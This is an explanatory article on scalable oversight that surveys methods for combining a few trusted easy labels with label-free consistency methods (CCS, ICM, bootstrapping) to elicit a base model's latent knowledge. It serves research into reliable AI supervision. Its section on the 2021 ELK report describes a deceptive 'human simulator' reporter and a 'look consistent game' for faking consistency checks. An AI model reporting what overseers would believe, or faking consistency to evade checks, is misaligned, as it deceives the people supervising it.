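# Combining a few trusted easy labels with label-free consistency methods

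## The problem: reliable labels for easy items, none for hard ones

Combining easy labels with label-free consistency is a way to get accurate judgements from a language model on questions that people cannot reliably answer themselves. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors have trouble checking.

Suppose a research group wants a model to judge claims at the edge of biology, such as whether a proposed mechanism really explains an experimental result. Nobody in the group can label those claims with confidence. They can reliably label much easier claims, but they don't care about having the model judge those. For example, anyone in the group can label "Seventy-one is larger than forty-eight" as true and "Nineteen is larger than sixty" as false, and can label hundreds of similar sentences with almost no mistakes.

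Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, turn this predicament into an experimental setup with three ingredients:

- an easy set, meaning a collection of easy items whose labels people can trust (one such item is an anchor);
- a hard set, meaning the unlabelled items of the task that matters;
- a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, before any further training.

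Their easy set contains number comparisons like the ones above. One of their hard sets contains candidate solutions to grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. People can mark these solutions, but the researchers withhold the correct labels during training and use them only to score the result, so GSM8K stands in for a task that nobody can mark.

Paying for more labels does not fully solve the shortage of reliable ones for hard items. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point to specialised physics questions that PhD holders and PhD students get wrong as much as 40% of the time. The base model is used for a related reason. Later stages of training usually rely on human labels and ratings, and a model trained on those can pick up the raters' mistakes or learn to produce false text that raters like.

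### Reading a model's internal state

The approach relies on latent knowledge, which is information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output states it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real question to see whether the model would keep answering wrongly. For most of their models, the prefix made little difference. For one, UnifiedQA, it cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. A small classifier reading the same model's internal state scored 82.1% without the prefix and 83.8% with it, so the information was still present internally when the output no longer reflected it.

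That classifier is a probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant offset, and σ is the squashing function. Training the probe changes θ and b but not the language model. If the items are labelled, we can find the weights with ordinary logistic regression.

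Without labels, contrast pairs can guide the choice of a probe's weights. A contrast pair is the same question completed with opposite answers, such as "Is 22+59=237? Yes" and "Is 22+59=237? No". The two texts produce different activations because they end in different words and because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same on the "No" side. Most of the remaining difference within a pair should then reflect truth. Since the answer cannot be both "Yes" and "No", the probe's two scores ought to add up to 1, and a researcher can train the probe towards that condition without knowing any of the answers.

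The consistency condition holds just as well if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so it cannot determine which is which. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues try both readings and keep the more accurate one, and Canavan and colleagues do much the same. This uses one bit of information from the hard labels, which a real user would not have. Reliable easy labels could in principle supply that bit, provided the probe treats easy and hard items alike.

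Researchers score probes by accuracy or by AUROC. Accuracy is the share of items the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so it needs no cut-off. Suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false claims score 0.7 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe gets three of the five right, or 60%; lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises that to 80%. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases, because the true claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false claim. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means the probe separates true from false well but ranks the false claims higher.

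### Easy labels alone

Easy labels on number comparisons indicate that a probe should learn "true" and not, say, "politely worded". But several concepts can fit every easy label. Among sentences of the form "A is larger than B", the true ones are exactly those whose first number is larger, and also exactly those a careful person would accept. These three descriptions are no longer equivalent for a claim about biology, and the easy labels don't determine which one the probe learned.

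Whether this happens in practice is an empirical matter, and the early news was good. Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions only and tested them on hard ones. They measured what they call the Supervision Gap Recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The measure compares a model's scores on hard test questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on nothing. If the model gets 50% with no training, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, then easy labels have recovered 80% of the gap between no training and hard training. Across four question-answering datasets, easy labels usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, sometimes with as few as ten easy examples in the prompt. They recovered less when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, 8th-grade examples recovered 74%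 of the gap and 3rd-grade examples 57%. Hase (2024) concluded in a post about the work, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought".

Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that easy examples teach the model little but draw out knowledge it already has, regardless of difficulty. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports a compatible result for probes. Its models answer truthfully when the context features a character named Alice and untruthfully when it features one named Bob. The researchers computed AUROC over the items on which the two characters disagree, so 1 means full agreement with Alice's correct answers and 0 means full agreement with Bob's. Restricting the training data to easy examples made the probes only slightly worse on hard ones, and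 probes trained on Alice's easy examples still recovered much of the truth on hard examples in Bob's contexts.

Later work was less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed on them, split each of six datasets into ten bins from easiest to hardest, and trained on one bin at a time. The model improved mostly on bins close in difficulty to the one it was trained on. When the gap between training and test difficulty was wide enough, the model sometimes did worse than it had without training.

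The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use "easy" in different senses. Kordi and colleagues mean easy for models, which they find has little to do with what people find easy. Hase and colleagues mostly mean easy for people. That is the relevant sense for anchors, since people have to label them, and an easy set chosen that way probably contains questions across much of the range of difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues also retrained all of a model's weights, which can do more damage than putting ten examples in a prompt. Still, Hase and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their optimistic figures. They needed correct answers to measure performance on hard questions, so they used only hard questions that people had managed to label. They therefore could not test unsolved scientific questions, the case that motivates this research.

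### Consistency alone

Label-free methods work directly on the hard items, so nothing learned on one task, such as arithmetic, has to carry over to another, such as biology. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on contrast pairs, and internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. Both are forms of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model's best judgement on a task without any outside labels.

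Label-free consistency methods don't specify which concept to find. In a hard set of statements by politicians, for example, "leans conservative" splits the statements into yes and no as neatly as "true" does, and a probe for political leaning can give confident, opposite scores to the two halves of every contrast pair. If the model represents political leaning more strongly than truth, the search will tend to find leaning, as several methods did in the 2026 stress tests by Canavan and colleagues.

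Combining the two sources makes sense because they fail in different ways. Consistency narrows the candidates to concepts that the model represents strongly on the hard items, and the trusted labels then rule out those that give wrong answers on the easy items. Political leaning, for example, should not predict which of two numbers is larger, so even a modest set of easy labels ought to count against it. The hope is that only truth passes both filters.

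### The 2021 proposal and its counterexample

The idea predates these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of a diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not forecast the picture. The report's goal is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

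They first propose training the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hoping that it still answers correctly in complicated ones. They then describe two reporters that this training cannot distinguish. The direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that. The person is right in every simple situation, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same scores. In a theft too complicated for a person to detect, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to motivate a new training method.

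Label errors make the problem worse, because if a person mislabels even one training situation, the human simulator reproduces the error and scores better than the direct translator. This is a strong reason to use only trustworthy anchors, even if that means having fewer of them.

Since labels alone cannot distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would apply only to the human simulator. They consider penalising complexity, computation time and several other properties. One proposal penalises inconsistency across inputs, and they give an example of how this might detect the human simulator.

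Suppose the vault's system performs an action X that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor puts the chance of tampering after X at 49% and the chance that the system protects the diamond at 1%. A person sees no significance in X and would put both at 1%. After X, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time, far more often than the person would expect. The human simulator interprets those videos using the person's beliefs, under which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. It therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both together about 0.5% of the time, which is what independence predicts. A penalty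 on unexplained negative correlations, like the one in the human simulator's reports, thus favours the direct translator.

The paper then gives its own counterexample. Instead of merely imitating people, a bad reporter can play the "look consistent game". It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for combinations of properties where those answers would show a revealing correlation, and shifts the answers to cancel it while keeping them compatible with the video. It repeats this until the remaining correlations are faint enough. All this work may still take less computation than honest translation, because the reporter needs only a model somewhat better than the person's to know which way to shift its answers. If the person's model of the world has N variables, one with 2N may be enough, while the predictor might have a trillion times N. Faking consistency then takes far less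 computation than translating the predictor, and training that rewards using less computation will favour the fake.

Christiano and colleagues base the specific construction on a more general argument. They doubt that any consistency checks are strong enough to rule out every false story, because such checks would determine the truth by themselves. They call their reasoning "very far from watertight" and leave open that some consistency check might give honest translation an advantage.

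The counterexample is more elaborate than it needs to be for present-day combinations. The 2021 penalty compares answers across many situations, whereas the contrast-pair condition requires only that a claim and its negation get opposite scores. The plain human simulator satisfies that condition without cheating, because a person who would reject a claim would accept its negation. It also matches every anchor, because people label the anchors. So neither the anchors nor the contrast-pair condition rules out "what a person would believe". The way a model represents the two concepts could still favour truth, for instance if truth is more prominent on the hard items, but only experiments on particular models can establish that.

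### How this differs from semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning is a standard technique that trains on a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones. For example, someone with ten thousand photographs might label two hundred and train on those labels together with the structure of the full collection. The two hundred are normally a random sample, so a rule that fits them will probably fit the rest, and holding fifty of them out of training gives an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole collection.

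In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe hybrid methods in which the labelled and unlabelled sets differ in difficulty, not size. The labelled items, or anchors, are unrepresentative because people chose them for being easy. A rule can fit all of them and still fail just where human judgement does, and testing it on held-out anchors will not reveal the failure. In their summary, Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure of this kind may go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

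### What counts as success

A combined method has to beat the better of its two parts on the hard set:

score(combined) > max(score(easy labels alone), score(consistency alone))

All three scores come from the same held-out hard items, with the same base model. The combination should beat the better of the two methods alone, because a weaker standard is easy to meet by accident. If easy labels alone reach 80%, consistency alone 65%, and the combination 75%, a paper could truthfully report a ten-point gain over consistency, even though the easy labels alone would do five points better.

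A combination that always scores close to the better of its two sources would be useful even if it never beat both, because a user without hard labels doesn't know which source is better. But the combination is motivated by a stronger claim, that trusted easy labels and consistency each exclude errors the other lets through. If that is right, the combination should at least sometimes score higher than either source alone.

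## Choosing the label-free objective

Anchors can only favour or reject concepts that the label-free method finds on the hard items, so the choice of that method comes first. Researchers have mostly used three: contrast-consistent search (CCS), internal coherence maximization (ICM) and bootstrapping, which feeds a model's own predictions back as examples for its next round. CCS requires the two halves of each contrast pair to fit together, while ICM and bootstrapping require each label to fit with the other labels.

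### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in 2022. It starts from contrast pairs, after subtracting the average "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation. The probe then gives each pair two scores, p⁺ for the text ending in "Yes" and p⁻ for the text ending in "No". Training changes the probe's weights to make this quantity, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

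(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe can achieve that without learning anything, by outputting 0.5 for every text. This is a degenerate solution, meaning one that scores well on the label-free objective without tracking the intended concept. The second part, the confidence term, penalizes that solution by squaring the smaller of the two scores. A pair with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss, while a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 adds only 0.01. The confidence term would also fail on its own, because a probe could make it zero by outputting 0 for every text. The consistency term penalizes that solution by adding 1 to the loss for each pair.

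Another useless probe would satisfy both terms perfectly by scoring 1 whenever the text ends in "Yes" and 0 whenever it ends in "No". Mean subtraction prevents this by making the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations each average zero. A linear probe's output (before squashing) then has the same average for both groups, so it can't be high for all of one and low for all of the other.

Mean subtraction works less well on unbalanced data. If every proposed solution in the training set is correct, then every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set, and CCS did much worse when all of them were correct. But it did at least as well as on balanced data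 when all of them were incorrect. The same reasoning predicts a failure in that case too, so it is only a tentative explanation.

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and picks "Yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. However, this doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine this without labels, at least in principle. If the probe puts two statements in opposite classes, one is true and the other false, so the statement "both of these hold" must be false. The class the probe assigns to that combined statement is therefore the "false" class. This works only if the model also represents the truth of compound statements.

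The 2022 experiments covered ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense questions, with equal numbers of each answer. Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question without examples, reached 67.2% after the researchers shifted its cut-off to balance the two answers. Logistic regression on the correct labels, the upper limit for this kind of probe, reached 83.7%. The four-point gain over prompting came largely from one model, T5, which gained almost 13 points, while RoBERTa lost two. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

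These are old, small models, and their accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but one finding still matters for anchors. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews alone, the probe averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than when they trained CCS on each dataset separately. They speculate that right and wrong answers differ more sharply in the activations when the task is easy. If so, an easy set and a hard set might share a direction for truth, and that direction might even be clearer in the easy set.

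### The principal-component variant

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no training loss. For each question, they subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation. They then found the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component) and classified each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. This scored 70.1%, only about a point below CCS.

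This casts doubt on the original explanation of CCS, that logical consistency identifies truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested that explanation by removing each term of the loss in turn. They used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and five datasets on which CCS does well. Their confidence term treated scores near 0 and near 1 alike. With only the consistency term, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%. With only the confidence term, it stayed between 81% and 100%.

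The confidence term appears to do more than block the solution in which every score is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution in other ways, by fixing the overall size of the probe's weights and removing directions along which the training activations do not vary, but accuracy did not recover. Their explanation is that a probe with weights of a fixed size can give confident scores only by pointing along a direction in which the activations spread widely. In contrast pairs, the feature that differs between the two halves often lies along such a direction.

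The consistency term has a related flaw. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every score is close to 0.5, so the two scores in every pair add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for *relative* consistency, where the two halves of each pair cancel well compared with how much the activations vary. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution.

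Its accuracy is similar to that of CCS, and it has the advantage of needing no random starting weights. Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times from different starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. On some datasets the start matters a lot. Schouten and Bloem found that on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, CCS averaged 71% accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 starts.

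The principal-component method also needs no random start, but it is more fragile. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the closing full stop instead of at the answer word, its score dropped to 51–56% on three datasets where CCS scored at least 92%. The eigenproblem versions performed about as well as CCS on all three. The eigenproblem therefore looks like the better default, and the principal component a quick first check. However, all of these probes tend to pick directions along which the activations are widely spread, so they find truth only where the model represents it prominently.

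### Internal coherence maximization

ICM searches over labels instead of probe weights. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give each item a provisional label, "True" or "False", and score the whole set of labels D:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can infer each label when shown all the others. For each item, the researchers prompt the base model with every other item and its current label, followed by the item itself, and read off the probability that the model gives to the item's current label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The term I counts violations of simple logical rules, such as "two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right" or "if A is better than B, then B is not better than A". The weight α usually starts at 50.

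Scoring labels jointly can give different answers from choosing each one separately. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sauces. Suppose a model gives 30% probability to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and splits the other 70% evenly among the four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise loses each separate question, with 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others.

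Wen and colleagues explain their score with four items about harmlessness. Item 1 is the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty, and item 2 is the reverse. Item 3 is the claim that hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and item 4 is the reverse. The rule against contradictory comparisons reduces the sixteen possible ways to label these items to four, because items 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must items 3 and 4.

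The table shows scores for three of those four labellings, plus one that breaks the rule. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each applies to all four labels in its row.

| Labels for items 1 to 4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label, given the others | U, with α = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, True, False, True | 0 | 0.90 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | 0.60 | −102 |
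| False, True, True, False | 0 | 0.30 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 2 | 0.95 | −14 |

The third labelling scores badly because it fits no single concept. It labels honesty as more harmless than lying, but cheating as more harmless than honest work. The second labelling is the exact reverse of the first and equally consistent. It scores lower only because "harmless" already has a meaning for the base model, which makes "honesty is more harmless" more likely than the reverse. Unlike the CCS loss, ICM's score can therefore determine which side is "true" without any labels, provided the model interprets the task description well.

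The last row shows that labelling everything "True" makes each label very easy to predict from the rest, and that the penalty for contradictions is too small to matter. As written, the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the two pairs subtract 4 points in total. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U by itself left many contradictions, so they repair them directly during the search.

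The number of possible labellings doubles with every item, so nobody can check them all. The search instead goes step by step:

1. Label eight items at random and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an item, either unlabelled or already labelled. The search strongly favours unlabelled items that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
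4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items involved and keep the pair with the highest U.
5. Keep the changes if U has gone up. If U has gone down, keep them with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and with the number of steps so far.

The repair comes before the decision in step 5 because a correct new label may contradict an older, wrong one, and without the repair the search would tend to reject the new label. The search also accepts some changes that lower the score, a technique from simulated annealing that keeps it from getting stuck with a mediocre set of labels. With the published settings, it accepts a five-point drop 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. It can also revisit items and correct early errors. Even starting from eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

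### How well ICM works

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot responses, and the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless one. ICM labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 training items per task. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained its weights further) on those labels and measured its accuracy on separate test items. For comparison, they fine-tuned on golden labels (the benchmark's correct labels), on ordinary human labels for Alpaca, and on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also trained CCS probes.

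| Accuracy, % | Golden or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 78.1 (golden) | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (golden) | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53 |

ICM comes within about a point of golden labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca it beats human labels, but the human training labels were noisy because each came from one annotator, whereas the test labels came from a majority vote of four.

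The table's comparison with CCS is less informative than it looks because it compares two ways of using a model as well as two objectives. The CCS figures come from a linear probe on a frozen model, though they are for the best layer and the better of the two readings. The ICM figures come from a fine-tuned model. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report a fairer comparison, in which a probe based on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS on several datasets. They point out that, for a probe, mutual predictability mostly rewards a wide margin between the two classes, much as the confidence term in CCS does. Fine-tuning probably accounts for a good deal of ICM's lead in the table.

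Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. In prompts, examples with ICM's labels worked substantially better than examples with the randomly corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree more closely with the model's own idea of the task. If so, that is good for accuracy, but it also implies that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern, which makes them harder to notice than random ones.

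In the test closest to a real hard set, the task is to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators scored 60%, while fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave 79.7% and on golden labels 80.5%. Shrivastava and colleagues later got about 75% from the same base model with plain zero-shot prompting, about ten points more than Wen and colleagues had reported. Most of the model's advantage over the annotators was therefore available without fine-tuning.

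Another group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), has since applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. With each of four base models, ICM reached at least 81% accuracy on Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral verdicts. It was weaker where the judgement involved weighing outcomes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on comparisons of how pleasant two outcomes are. These datasets count a label as correct if the crowd agreed on it, so a model could score just as highly by predicting what people would call wrong as by judging what is wrong.

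In the largest test, Anthropic used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the base model of its commercial assistant, Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained an assistant by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. They trained a second assistant the same way from production-grade human labels. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus then graded both. Their average scores matched, but the ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

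ICM had done better in an earlier round. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. They attribute the later weakness on maths and code to the quality of the human labels there, which seems plausible. People can also check many maths and code answers with near certainty, so trusted labels may help most in those subjects.

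### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping dispenses with both the score and the search. Shrivastava and colleagues, in work from January 2026, wanted to know which parts of ICM mattered, and built simpler methods out of those parts. Their bootstrapping procedure has two rounds:

1. Ask the base model about a random subset of the unlabelled items, with no examples in the prompt, and record its answers.
2. Put eight of those items and answers into the prompt as examples, half of them "True" and half "False", and have the model label a new subset.
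3. Use these newer labels as examples for the items of interest, with as many as 128 in the prompt.

For fine-tuning, the last step instead produces training labels, using prompts with 32 examples. The researchers can also enforce consistency between rounds. On GSM8K, for instance, they mark the highest-scoring solution and any others with the same numerical answer as true, and the rest as false. If no solution scores above zero, they mark them all as false.

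They measured how much of the gap between no supervision and golden labels each method closed, which is the same idea as the Supervision Gap Recovered. The ranges below cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Method | Share of gap closed by prompting | Share of gap closed by fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Two rounds of bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

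As the first row shows, adding examples with random labels to the prompt closed more than half the gap, which is surprising because random labels carry no information about which answers are right. The examples do show the model what the items look like and that the expected answer is "True" or "False", which is evidently much of the difficulty for a base model. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of using golden labels.

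Better labels still help on GSM8K. Prompts with random labels stalled at about 61%, while prompts with golden labels rose to about 68%. Bootstrapping needed two rounds to make up much of the difference, and choosing only the model's most confident predictions as examples added little after the second round.

These results change how ICM's results should be interpreted. Shrivastava and colleagues call matching golden labels on these benchmarks "not a very high bar". Formatting also caused part of the original gap. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing it improved the zero-shot results a little and the random-label results more. Anchors in a prompt might likewise help merely by showing the format. Shuffling their labels and measuring how much of the benefit remains would test for this.

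The theory of Qiu and colleagues suggests why such a simple method can stand in for ICM. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model, computed by predicting each answer from the ones before it. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, which takes more compute and in practice limits it to tasks with a few fixed answers. Simple bootstrapping adds answers one at a time, and Qiu and colleagues prove that this approximates sampling sets of answers in proportion to their joint probability. The approximation gets worse as one tries to favour the most coherent sets more strongly.

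Their paper also shows that, when some correct labels are available, coherence limits how far accuracy on the labelled items can differ from overall accuracy. The proof assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of all the items, so the guarantee does not extend to anchors, which are not a random sample.

### Leakage in TruthfulQA

The TruthfulQA results deserve less weight than the others. Wen and colleagues describe their logical rule for this dataset as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule actually used was stronger and relied on the correct labels. Under that rule, two answers to a question must receive the same predicted label if their correct labels match, and different predicted labels if they don't.

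One question is which city is the biggest in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same correct label, so the rule allows only "all true" or "all false" for these four. A model that can confidently label Rome can therefore infer the other three labels. Four different cities can't all be the biggest, so labelling them all true makes an implausible prompt, and mutual predictability may score "all false" higher for that reason alone.

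Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule in their experiments to make their results comparable, so their TruthfulQA figures have the same problem. The leak is unlikely to explain everything, because Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule. GSM8K is the safer guide, since its rule uses only the solutions' numerical answers.

### Making the choice

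**Access to activations.** CCS and similar probes need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. ICM and bootstrapping need only the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". Where activations are available, a probe can pick up information that the model's output does not reflect.

ICM depends on logical constraints more for some tasks than for others. Without them, it almost always gave every Alpaca item the same label, but it rarely did this on TruthfulQA. Several candidate answers to one question provide a constraint naturally. The biology group's claims might each stand alone, but the group could write the negation of every claim and require the two to have opposite labels. CCS also needs only such pairs. These constraints help when labelling the training data, but it may not be possible to enforce them later, when the model has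 to judge a single claim with no rival answer.

**Size of the data.** Probes can work with very little data. Burns and colleagues sometimes got good results from a single contrast pair, though these varied a lot between datasets. Bootstrapping works well with about 2,000 items. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set to about 30,000, golden labels gained about ten points, while the label-free methods gained less and in most cases nothing. Some runs collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Generating all the labels once, instead of relabelling during training, avoided the collapse but brought no improvement. Golden labels probably gained more because a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas label-free methods can only draw out what it already represents. Nobody has published the same comparison for ICM.

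**Compute.** Each step of ICM requires running the model once for every item labelled so far, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items takes at least 33,000 runs, and 2,560 items take at least 3.3 million. The compute for bootstrapping grows in proportion to the number of items. Using Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end Nvidia chips, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with ICM, but only about 40 minutes to label 1,000 by bootstrapping with up to 128 examples. Alizadeh and colleagues cut their Norm Bank data from about 1.7 million judgements to 2,024 because ICM needs so much compute. Wen and colleagues used a faster variant for the Claude assistant. It splits the data into parts and relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the rest. The labelled items no longer have to fit in one prompt, but this variant requires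 repeated fine-tuning.

On this evidence, ICM is hard to recommend for a first attempt. It needs far more compute than bootstrapping to produce labels of similar accuracy, and Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on two datasets. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM for their stress tests. A group with access to activations can also run a CCS-style probe with little extra compute and compare its answers with those from bootstrapping. Both methods tend to work best when the hard set contains a fair mix of true and false items. The group can't check this directly without labels, and the mix will usually be lopsided in a search for rare failures, such as malicious code among thousands of harmless scripts.

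## Which wrong labellings the objective accepts

A label-free objective can only check whether labels fit together, and many wrong labellings do. The main kinds differ in what it takes to exclude them:

| Wrong labelling | What can exclude it |
| --- | --- |
| Every score at one half | CCS's confidence term |
| The same label everywhere | Mean subtraction in CCS, a logical rule in ICM |
| True and false swapped | A task description, some logical rules, or an outside label |
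| Labels that track another consistent feature | Outside labels on items where that feature and truth disagree |
| Labels for a concept the user did not have in mind | Outside labels, or a clearer task description |

### Every score at one half

CCS's confidence term excludes this solution, but it has a slight downward bias because it rewards scores near 0 and not scores near 1. If a probe had to output the same number for every text, the loss would be lowest at 0.4. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, see no reason to want this bias and instead use a symmetric term, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

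ICM doesn't have this problem, because it must label each item either "True" or "False".

### The same label everywhere

Mutual predictability favours this solution, so ICM relies on its logical rules to exclude it.

When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search almost always collapsed in this way on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA, where the change was nearly harmless. In general, the best runs without rules were often as good as the best runs with them, but the results varied more because some runs collapsed. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the more important part of the score, but they don't explain why the two datasets differ. Perhaps the base model separates true from false answers more sharply than better from worse chatbot responses, so that on TruthfulQA the sensible labelling can score about as well as the uniform one.

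The exact form of the rule also affects which wrong labellings the objective accepts. The rule that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right excludes labelling every answer true, but it permits labelling every answer false, since every proposed answer might be wrong. A rule that a claim and its negation must get opposite labels excludes both labellings, which is another reason for the biology group to write out the negation of each claim.

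Collapse is at least easy to notice without any correct labels, because one only has to count how often each label occurs.

### True and false swapped

Reversing the sign of a linear probe's weights and offset turns every score p into 1 − p. With the symmetric confidence term, this leaves the loss unchanged on every dataset, so more unlabelled data cannot help choose between the two labellings.

Researchers usually report the better of the two directions, as Burns and colleagues did. Choosing it requires labels, and the choice can matter a great deal because a probe with 80% accuracy in one direction has 20% in the other.

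Reporting the accuracy of the better direction also raises the score expected by chance. Random guesses scored this way average about 54% on 100 test items and about 51% on 933, the size of Wen and colleagues' Alpaca test set. Their CCS probe scored 53% on that set, but they had also picked the best layer, so it may have done no better than guessing. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, points out that probes with random weights also score above 50% and recommends them as the baseline.

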